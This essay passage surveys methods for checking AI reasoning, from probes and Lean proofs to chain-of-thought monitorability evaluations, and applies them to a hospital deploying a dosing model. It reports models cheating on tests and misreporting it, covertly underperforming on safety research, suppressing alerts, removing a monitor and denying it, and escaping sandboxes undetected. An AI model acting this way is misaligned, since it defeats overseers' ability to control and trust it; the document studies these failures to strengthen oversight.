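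In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model to play Countdown with six numbers. For example, to make 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, a player can multiply 10 by 50 and subtract 75. Some moves use up numbers in a way that makes the target unreachable, so the player has to go back to an earlier position. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable.

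A probe applied at the end of each attempt ranked a randomly chosen successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. Applied earlier, it was less accurate but still well above chance. The earlier predictions would be more useful, because by the end the text contains the finished calculation, which a short program could check with certainty. However, the probes were tested only on the kind of puzzle they were trained on.

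The researchers then added the probe's direction and two alternatives to the activations while the model was working, to see if its answers would improve. In the best cases shown, this corrected 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 correct ones wrong. A probe can be a useful warning without improving the reasoning. But if its signal is only correlated with correct reasoning on familiar puzzles, that correlation may not hold on new ones.

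Probes have also predicted whether intermediate answers are correct in much larger reasoning models. Nwadike and colleagues point out that an earlier study of this kind excluded unfinished attempts from parts of its analysis. When they repeated its set-up with a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025, 56.7% of the attempts exceeded the 10,000-token limit. Many of those were probably attempts at harder problems, where a warning would be most useful.

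Probes can also estimate how hard a problem is before the model answers. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models. On competition mathematics, where difficulty ratings came from human results, the best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the ratings (1 would mean an identical order). On GSM8K, where ratings came from language models' results, the best correlation was 0.58. The two sets differ in more than the source of the ratings, so the comparison is rough. But when the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, the signal for human-based ratings strengthened and the signal for model-based ratings weakened.

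Someone deciding whether to trust an answer needs to know whether this model is likely to fail, and Kordi and colleagues found that what people find difficult is a poor guide to that. Probes also require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

### What a machine-checked proof certifies

Mathematics has a much stronger check in Lean, the proof-verifying program mentioned in the fourth section. Authors write statements and proofs in Lean's programming language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every inference follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. The kernel applies the same check regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or how hard it was to find, so it is as reliable for hard proofs as for easy ones.

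On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they cover 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. Many of the proofs have Lean versions, and OpenAI says some of the results without one could contain errors.

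Some errors were found almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Those 17 are 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true share with errors could be much higher, because hardly anyone had had time to read them. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computing by ChatGPT Pro. Expert review of a major result typically takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI also chose which results to publish, so the manuscripts don't show how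 often the model's proofs are wrong in general.

Lean catches mistakes such as a sign error that invalidates an argument. When a Lean proof is complete, Lean's kernel checks the argument and readers only have to check the formal statement and its definitions, which can save them a lot of work. OpenAI had released ten earlier results in August with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs of all ten. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contained no instance of "sorry", the word that lets an author leave a gap in a proof. Lean also lets authors add their own axioms, so a careful reader has to look for those too.

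Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For example, it can prove that there is a real number x with 1/x = 0. Its standard mathematical library defines division by zero as zero, so x = 0 satisfies the formula, although no number does in ordinary mathematics. A formal statement can also be weaker than the original problem. One type of error in Guo and colleagues' list is proving only that A implies B when the task was to prove that each implies the other. Lean would accept a correct proof of the weaker claim.

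The risk is greater when the same model writes both the proof and the formal version, because it can misread the problem the same way both times. OpenAI followed this procedure for the August results, according to its description quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. An expert therefore still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. The statement may be only a few lines long, but the definitions behind it can be long and easy to get subtly wrong.

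Until recently, the main obstacle to using Lean was translating proofs into it. Zhong and colleagues still describe formal proof as requiring expert knowledge and extensive manual effort, but in research mathematics this is changing quickly. In September, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid motion. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

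### Fields without a proof checker

Making translation into formal language easier won't give most other fields an equivalent of Lean. Mathematicians can state their axioms and definitions completely, and a proof needs no further facts about the world. But a medical diagnosis depends on observations that may be wrong or missing, and a legal argument depends on how a court reads words such as "reasonable". Even for the short stories about families in *VeryTrace*, programs could do almost none of the checking.

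Software and chip design come closest, because engineers can prove that a program or circuit meets a formal specification. But a specification can be wrong in the same way as a Lean statement. A proof that a braking system responds within half a second is little help if it has to respond within a fifth of a second.

In other fields, a program can check only parts of the reasoning. For example, it can confirm that a dose of 5 mg per kilogram comes to 310 mg for a patient who weighs 62 kg, but checking the arithmetic doesn't show whether that dose is safe if the patient has failing kidneys.

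## How well do monitors that read the reasoning work, and is that changing?

When no program can check all of a model's reasoning, a developer can still have another model read it for signs of misconduct, such as breaking a rule, deceiving the user or cheating on a test. Monitors usually do this, whereas verifiers look for mistakes.

Suppose a company asks a model to repair a program that fails one of its tests. If the model tries to repair the program but fails, a verifier should reject the result, while a monitor has no misbehavior to flag. If the model instead deletes the failing test, a verifier that only runs the tests will accept the program, because all the remaining tests pass. A monitor that reads the model's plan to delete the test can flag it without knowing how to repair the program, so a monitor can sometimes be useful on problems it couldn't solve itself.

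The two jobs overlap. *Technical primer* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes mistakes among the things monitoring should detect. The jobs are hardest to separate when a model does poor work on purpose, because the monitor then has to judge whether the model could have done better.

A monitor can also work from an incomplete record of the model's reasoning, as long as the text contains enough for it to detect the target behaviour. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 while doing a long multiplication. The text is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply the missing step can still follow it.

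### OpenAI's three kinds of test

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of monitorability, set in 24 environments. They fall into three groups.

Intervention tests, such as the hint test in the sixth section, change something in the model's situation and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. Process tests use problems that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to use the model's reasoning or actions to predict something that researchers can measure independently, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task.

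*Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on the suite, uses the same measure as Xiong and colleagues and calls it g-mean². It is the share of real cases flagged multiplied by the share of other cases cleared. If 40 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and a monitor flags 36 of them and clears 816 of the other 960, its score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

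The score does not depend on how common cheating is, which makes tests easier to compare but hides the number of false alarms. The monitor in this example raises 144 false alarms, four times the number of real cases it finds. Serious misconduct is probably much rarer in ordinary use. When OpenAI later simulated 54,218 internal programming tasks with GPT-6 Astra, its monitor flagged only 34 for serious misconduct. A monitor that wrongly flagged 15% of such tasks would raise more than 8,000 false alarms, so a good score on the suite doesn't mean people could act on every alert.

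In April 2026, OpenAI released most of the test data and some of the code, but left out tests that use private or restricted data. Guan and colleagues also corrected a flaw in the scoring of intervention tests, which run each problem 30 times with a change and 30 times without it. Even if the change has no effect, the behaviour will by chance be more common in the runs with the change in nearly half of cases. The original method kept those cases, so it could lower a monitor's score for missing an influence that didn't exist.

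The new method uses 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. With 18 runs of each kind, an increase from 6 wrong answers to 14 passes this check, but an increase from 6 to 9 does not. If the same runs were used for both steps, a problem selected because its effect looked unusually large by chance would get an inflated score.

The correction explained why, in tests of deliberate underperformance, models had seemed to become harder to monitor during a large training run. The instruction to underperform had almost stopped working, so monitors had hardly anything to detect. OpenAI published the correction more than four months before it reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor.

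### How much reading the reasoning helps

In almost every setting in the December 2025 suite, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR tested whether models could complete a side task without a monitor noticing. With GPT-5, access to the reasoning raised the share of side tasks the monitor caught by more than 50 percentage points.

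The increase was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR had only summaries of that model's reasoning, which may have left out useful evidence. The monitors also caught Claude very often without seeing its reasoning, so there was less room for improvement.

Reading the reasoning may also help a weaker monitor oversee a stronger model. When METR's monitors saw no reasoning, their chance of missing the side task seemed to depend on how far the model's time horizon exceeded their own. OpenAI found that a monitor's results improved faster with more thinking time when it could read the chain of thought.

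OpenAI also found that models became easier to monitor when it let them reason for longer. This is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' finding that harder questions made their models less monitorable, because OpenAI kept the questions the same.

Developers can make monitoring easier by using a smaller model that reasons for longer, which can sometimes match the capability of a larger one that reasons briefly. This requires more computing, and OpenAI calls the extra cost a monitorability tax. However, OpenAI measured capability with mathematics, science and programming questions fairly close to the training material, and notes that the trade-off may differ on problems unlike that material. The larger model might do better on an unfamiliar problem even if the two score the same on familiar ones.

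Another way to get more text is to ask the model afterwards whether it did anything questionable and read its reasoning about that question. This helped most when the original reasoning was short. Reading only the model's answers helped less, so the reasoning contained information that the model left out of its answers.

Records of a model's reasoning also help investigators after something has gone wrong. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an outside investigation and wrote that it would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026).

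### When reading it helps less

The suite had weaknesses from the start. Monitorability was very low on one test of whether models change their answers to please the user. Each test also covers only one aspect of the reasoning, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

More text can mislead a monitor. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. This is a particular problem when the actions look harmless by themselves, since a monitor that trusts an innocent explanation may miss the misconduct.

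In other cases the monitor has little reasoning to read. In July 2026, UK AISI described tests in which it gave five leading models difficult cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs each. All five broke the rules of a task in some runs. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that some models wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that broke the rules. Others considered whether the step was cheating and took it anyway. When asked afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

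### Can models control what they write?

All these methods would become less reliable if a model could control what its chain of thought (CoT) reveals. Researchers test this by measuring CoT controllability, which is how often a model can follow instructions about its reasoning.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test with over 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a question from an existing test with an instruction, such as to reason only in lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The 13 models tested included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, according to Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. They followed the instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Often a model wrote that it was breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it.

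Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more reinforcement learning. During training on mathematics, one small model's controllability score fell more than tenfold. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores only slightly. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time and began to report it for each new model.

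Six months later the scores were very different. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* gives these figures for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, taken from the safety document OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Instructions about the reasoning followed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

These percentages aren't directly comparable with the range from March, which wasn't limited to chains of this length. The difference between the three models is still large enough to matter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, the opposite of what the company had seen in earlier models.

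The length limit also affects how to interpret the 60.9%, because a high score on short chains doesn't imply similar control over long ones. If Astra had the same chance of slipping in every stretch of 1,000 tokens, it would follow an instruction through 10,000 tokens less than 1% of the time. The real decline is probably slower, because some instructions are much easier to follow than others.

Controllability is also only a proxy for the ability to hide misconduct. Writing in lowercase doesn't conceal anything, and a model that can avoid a word might still be unable to carry out a complicated plan without writing about it. An ideal test would check whether models that had developed harmful goals on their own could keep those goals out of their reasoning. In the March tests, the models were following a user's instructions.

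A low score isn't proof of safety either, since some harmful actions take no written reasoning.

A later OpenAI study, published in November 2026, supports this caution. It examined how the company's models had changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitoring in some of the tests. The researchers therefore treat such control as an indirect sign of risk.

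### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also tested Astra's monitorability directly, comparing monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions and outputs, or everything. It reports that a monitor can learn substantially less from Astra's chain of thought than from those of earlier models.

Actions alone were often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour. They were much less informative about subtle misconduct, such as deliberately doing badly on a safety test, because poor results can also come from a lack of ability. The reasoning would be most useful in these cases, but Astra could underperform undetected when OpenAI prompted it to. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

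Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows how well Astra can evade monitoring, not how often it does. In the simulated programming tasks mentioned above, Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct, while GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra might therefore misbehave less often but be harder to catch when it does. Some of the drop in flags could also be due to the monitor missing more misconduct, since OpenAI's labels in that simulation relied on the chain of thought.

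OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning needed for a task inside ordinary, unrelated text. It suggests that the risk is largely limited to misconduct the model can carry out without written reasoning. However, Astra can do more without written reasoning than earlier models could.

By November, the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Its safety document, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. According to thezvi, monitors that saw both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

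### Harder problems without written steps

The sixth section's argument that models must write out their reasoning on hard tasks depends on how much they can do without writing. AISI measured this by having models solve mathematics problems without showing work, and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty and apply only to mathematics.

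OpenAI saw the same change in its own tests. Some tasks required an immediate numerical answer, so the model couldn't do its working in the answer or in calls to other software. OpenAI has no plans to offer users Astra without reasoning, but a model that needs fewer written steps can also leave more out of its written reasoning.

Models can now complete a wider range of tasks without leaving evidence in their reasoning, and a monitor designed for an earlier model may depend on text that a newer one no longer needs to write. This doesn't refute the argument that sufficiently long tasks require written reasoning. A task that would take a person several days may still need a great deal of it.

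### Why are models becoming harder to monitor?

Инк reports that OpenAI's November study linked the loss of transparency to growing capability, model architecture, training methods and efforts to cut computing costs. The last of these is the monitorability tax in reverse, because a company that handles millions of requests can save money by using a larger model that writes less, but the model's reasoning will be harder to monitor.

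Before Astra's release, safety researchers worried that its reported architecture would move more of the reasoning out of the text. Kahn (2026), in *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture*, describes a report that part of the model reuses its layers in a loop, like the Ouro models in the sixth section. According to Infobae, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the original report confused but gave no details.

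In September, OpenAI said it was quite confident that changes in architecture did not explain the difference in controllability. This is consistent with the November account, because architecture could let a model do more without writing even if it doesn't improve the model's control over what it writes. OpenAI found that the two abilities rose together, but that doesn't show whether one causes the other.

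Another possible cause is training that rewards or penalises the reasoning itself. If harmless-looking reasoning earns a higher reward, a model can learn to write it without changing its behaviour. OpenAI tries to avoid such training, but discovered that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of some earlier models. It concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judges that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did no significant direct grading of Astra's chains of thought.

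### The AI Security Institute's findings

AISI had predicted some of these changes. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues assessed how oversight of AI might change in *Loss of Oversight*, drawing on 25 expert interviews, published research and internal analysis. They expected the foundations of oversight to weaken unless developers and others took effective action. Taylor's personal view was that oversight at the time was fairly decent, and that people could usually catch an AI system that deliberately did something bad.

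On 2 December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The evidence came from testing new models before release.

In one experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can access. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was 32% for a newer model from an unnamed developer, which AISI calls DERWENT, and below 15% for earlier models.

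These percentages leave out runs in which a model refused to try. Mythos refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the rate for the released model in ordinary use could be far lower.

The experiment also can't show how well monitors that read the reasoning would have done, because this monitor didn't read any. It does show that falling back on monitoring actions alone is becoming less safe as models improve, although the monitor caught nearly all of the most complicated escapes.

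AISI's findings on models' control over their reasoning agree with OpenAI's. Newer models were better at leaving material out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models leave material out in ordinary use. Both organisations tested Astra, so their agreement on that model is not evidence about the whole industry. But AISI also tested other developers' models, and Google DeepMind acknowledges that its Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than earlier versions.

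Both also found that models often notice when they are being tested. In one of AISI's tests, Mythos considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of runs. In OpenAI's simulated programming tasks, Astra's reasoning showed such awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also wrote less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its chain of thought. A monitor's test score may therefore be a poor guide to how well the monitor will work when the model believes its work is real.

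AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. It saw no sign that the decline would reverse by itself.

### Poor work that monitors did not flag

OpenAI's researchers found a more ordinary problem while using Astra for safety research. In passages quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, they describe sessions in which Astra abandoned working solutions or reported obstacles that didn't exist. In most of these sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misconduct.

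The researchers tested whether the subject of the work mattered by giving Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on improving AI capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16% when they were described as capabilities work. Adding an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half.

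Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks a simpler explanation is that the model judged the tasks questionable but avoided refusing openly. A verifier checking one of these tasks would have found only incomplete work, which is common on hard problems. The researchers could measure the effect only by comparing many tasks that were identical except for their description, and someone who gives a model a single new problem can't make that comparison.

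## What monitoring is needed before high-stakes use?

A hospital, for example, has to decide in advance which cases a model may handle and how to catch its mistakes, because it can't test the model's advice on many matched versions of the same patient. Reasoning models get very high scores on medical exams, yet small changes to the questions can lower those scores substantially.

### Exam questions with one option changed

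In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers". After a clinician checked whether this was now the right answer, 68 questions remained. Six models answered both versions of these questions in March and April 2025, prompted to reason step by step.

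| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

Three models share a row because the article's text and table are inconsistent about which drop belongs to which model. The article's confidence interval limits may also be slightly off, because they are all multiples of 1/74 rather than 1/68.

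The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the fewest points. Still, R1's wrong answers rose from 5 to 11, and o3-mini's rose from 3 to 14.

The altered questions are probably harder for anyone, so Bedi and colleagues go too far in arguing that a model that truly reasoned would do equally well on both versions. A test-taker can find the best of several options by comparing them, but has to be confident that every other option is wrong to choose "none". No doctors took the altered test, so we don't know how much their scores would have dropped. Still, a hospital can't assume that a model that scores above 90% on standard questions will score similarly on slightly different ones.

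All six models are now old. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, a study from July 2026, uses a stricter design. It retests each model only on MedQA questions it has already answered correctly, so missing knowledge is a less likely explanation for a later failure. The alterations include replacing the right option with "none of the options are correct" and adding sentences that make a wrong answer sound common. This design has its own bias. Some of the original right answers will have been lucky guesses, so a model would lose a few points even if the questions were unchanged.

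Accuracy also falls with difficulty on unaltered questions. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026) tested four reasoning models on 793 questions from the 2019 and 2025 Japanese national medical exams, and they scored between 95.6% and 97.2%. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 98.4% of the easy questions right and 93.2% of the difficult ones, so its error rate was more than four times as high on the difficult questions.

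Questions about treatment are often about what would have happened if the doctor had chosen differently. *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models* (2026) tested several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, on HIV drugs, their interactions and their side effects. The models answered these counterfactual questions less consistently than questions about which things tend to occur together. Answers also differed more between models than within a single model.

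None of these studies covers a model as new as GPT-6 Astra, so a hospital can't use them to estimate how large a drop in accuracy to expect today. They do suggest that the hospital should measure accuracy separately on routine and unusual cases.

### How many errors get through

Suppose a hospital wants a model to propose drug doses, and a monitor checks each proposal. In this invented example, the monitor catches 80% of the errors in routine cases but only 50% in harder ones, and it also flags 5% of correct proposals.

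| | Routine cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong doses | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Errors caught | 160 | 1,000 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 490 | 400 |
| All alerts | 650 | 1,400 |

The monitor misses 25 times as many errors in the harder cases, because the model makes ten times as many and the monitor misses a larger share of them. But the number of alerts only about doubles, so staff watching them would get little warning of how many more errors were being missed.

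A few hard cases can account for most of the harm. If 500 of 10,000 patients are hard cases, the monitor misses 50 errors among them and 38 among the 9,500 routine ones.

The hospital might want to show that the model's error rate is below 0.1% before using it. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of getting n cases in a row right would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

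0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

So the hospital needs about 3,000 cases with no errors. If it finds one error, it needs about 4,700 cases in all. A specialist who spends ten minutes on each case would take 500 hours to check 3,000. The cases also have to be different, because asking 60 questions 50 times each mostly shows how the model does on those 60.

The result holds only for cases like those in the sample. If 5% of the 3,000 cases are hard, the model has been right on only 150 hard cases, so its error rate on them could still be 2%, which is 20 times the rate the hospital wanted to rule out.

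### Knowing which cases the tests cover

The hospital therefore has to state the range of difficulty it tested, for example adults with normal kidney function who take no more than five other drugs. It can't rely only on what doctors find difficult, since Kordi and colleagues found that this is a poor guide to what models find difficult. Collecting enough rare cases takes the most work. If one patient in 500 has a certain combination of illnesses, the hospital needs the records of about 150,000 patients to find 300 such cases.

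A stated range helps only if the software recognises cases outside it, because otherwise the model will answer those too. Simple rules can catch some of them, such as sending every patient with an abnormal kidney test to a pharmacist. Probes that estimate difficulty from the model's activations might catch more, if the hospital had access to them.

In the example with 500 hard cases in 10,000, suppose a detector diverts 80% of the hard cases and 5% of the routine ones to staff. Missed errors among the remaining cases fall from 88 to about 46, but staff have to handle 875 cases themselves, more than half of them routine cases within the tested range.

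No detector will catch every relevant difference. Bedi and colleagues changed only one answer option in each question they altered, so a detector that checked the patient's age, illness and drugs would have flagged none of those questions.

### Checks that do not depend on the model

Someone or something other than the model should check the important steps. A model that both proposes a dose and checks it may misread the patient's record the same way twice. Ordinary software can redo the arithmetic and look up the maximum dose, and a pharmacist can judge the rest.

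Even a human check may be less independent than it looks. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, June 2026) examined how AI companies oversee the agents that write their code. The team, which included researchers from Oxford and SaferAI, used three analysis methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One is used to find harm that can arise from normal variation in several parts of a system, even when every part works as designed.

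Carlucci and colleagues describe a process in which a human reviewer receives an agent's code together with the agent's own explanation of it. The reviewer reads the explanation before or alongside the code, and then tends to confirm the stated intention instead of judging the code independently. They argue that this affects even a careful reviewer with plenty of time.

They worked from public documents and did not observe any reviewers, so they can't say how strong the effect is in practice. There is some direct evidence that people can do worse with AI help. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) cites a field experiment with 758 consultants in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's abilities. The experiment doesn't show whether explanations caused the drop.

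One remedy is to have the pharmacist choose a dose before seeing the model's proposal. This uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save, so a hospital might do it only for the riskiest drugs and a random sample of the rest. An automated monitor can still read the model's reasoning, since doing so usually helps monitors detect misconduct. Because the pharmacist chooses without seeing the proposal, the two checks are less likely to miss the same error.

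The checks can also lose their independence gradually. Carlucci and colleagues point out that an agent's code, tests and documentation build up in a company's codebase, where they become the standard for judging later work. If the agent consistently misses a certain kind of error, the tests will eventually miss it too.

The model must also be unable to switch off its monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* describes two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026. One agent was told not to send Slack messages, took this to include automatic security alerts, and suppressed them. Another removed a safety monitor while copying code and later wrongly denied doing so. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation. Preventing an agent from disabling its monitor requires separate permissions and, in practice, separate staff to manage them.

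### Measuring the monitor on hard cases

A monitor's detection rate on easy cases is a poor guide to its rate on hard ones, so the hospital has to measure detection on cases as hard as those in actual use. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 90% of errors, it would have to catch 29 out of 29. At the invented error rates above, finding 29 errors takes about 145 hard cases or 1,450 routine ones. But each hard case takes longer to check, and experts may disagree about the right answer.

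Planting errors takes less work than collecting the ones a model makes, but planted errors may be easier to spot. For example, a wrong dose that follows from a plausible misreading of the record is probably harder to notice than a random number.

Once the system is in use, the hospital should also check some of the cases the monitor passed, or it will never learn what the monitor misses. OpenAI does something similar with its agents. Simple classifiers screen much of their activity first, and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of what passes this screening goes on to further review. (Major training runs and internal coding skip the screening and go straight to a more thorough reviewer.)

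In the hospital example, checking a random 5% of the unflagged hard cases would find about 50 missed errors in 430 cases. Checking 5% of the unflagged routine cases would find only two in about 470. Random checks therefore quickly show when a monitor does badly on hard cases, but when errors are rare they give only a rough estimate of how many it misses.

### Reviewing before the action takes effect

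A correct alert doesn't prevent harm if it comes after the action it warns about, such as giving a patient a drug. Carlucci and colleagues found that Anthropic and OpenAI both described monitoring coding agents after a session ends. A warning could therefore arrive after someone had approved and merged the code.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* shows that monitoring can have wide coverage but late review. OpenAI said it monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of about 30 minutes. At Anthropic, an automated system did most of the screening, and people read roughly thirty summaries a week.

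OpenAI has since sped up its monitoring. In August 2026, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff then had 30 minutes to establish that a likely security violation was a false alarm. If they couldn't, they had to pause the activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

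The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that when a model reached the live internet in September, OpenAI's monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the incident three minutes later. OpenAI also tested the improved system on a simulation of the July attack on Hugging Face. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' initial escape, more than 30 hours earlier than the point at which the agents in the real attack breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, though OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it improved the system.

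A 30-minute delay would have been short enough in July, but it is too long for an injection that a nurse gives five minutes after the model proposes it. The hospital therefore has to wait for the review to finish before taking any action it can't undo. It can be less strict about a draft letter, which someone can correct later. Holding back actions takes staff time, and in an emergency the delay can itself harm the patient, so the model may be unsuitable for the cases where speed matters most.

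### Retesting and having a fallback

When a developer replaces a model, the system's behaviour changes suddenly, but the monitor and the alert thresholds still fit the old model. Carlucci and colleagues call this a model swap discontinuity. It can happen even if the new model is better on average, for example if it writes down less of its reasoning.

The hospital should therefore repeat its tests after each change to the model, the monitor or the software around them. That could mean another 3,000 cases and 500 hours of specialists' time. It will also need new cases, since the old ones may be in the new model's training data. The hospital could test less often by keeping one version for as long as the developer supports it, but it would then be using an older model when better ones are available.

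Regular checks are necessary even when the model stays the same, because people change how they use it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how staff might make exceptions to permissions, remove monitoring rules that never caught anything, and leave review requirements unchanged while the workload grows. Each decision can seem sensible, but together they weaken every safeguard at once.

Tests run before use will also miss some failures. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways the company's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of the model's whole course of action before restoring limited access.

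A hospital could take the same steps only if it had enough trained staff to take over from the model, and those staff regularly practiced setting doses themselves. In the earlier example, staff already handle 875 of every 10,000 cases. If the model becomes unavailable, they have to handle all 10,000 or postpone the less urgent ones.

Someone must also have the authority to stop using the model. Carlucci and colleagues examined AI companies' published safety frameworks and found a named role that could extend a model's use before an audit was complete, but none that could reduce it. A role with the power to reduce use may exist inside the companies, but outsiders can't verify that.

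### What developers propose

A hospital could present its evidence on all these points as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

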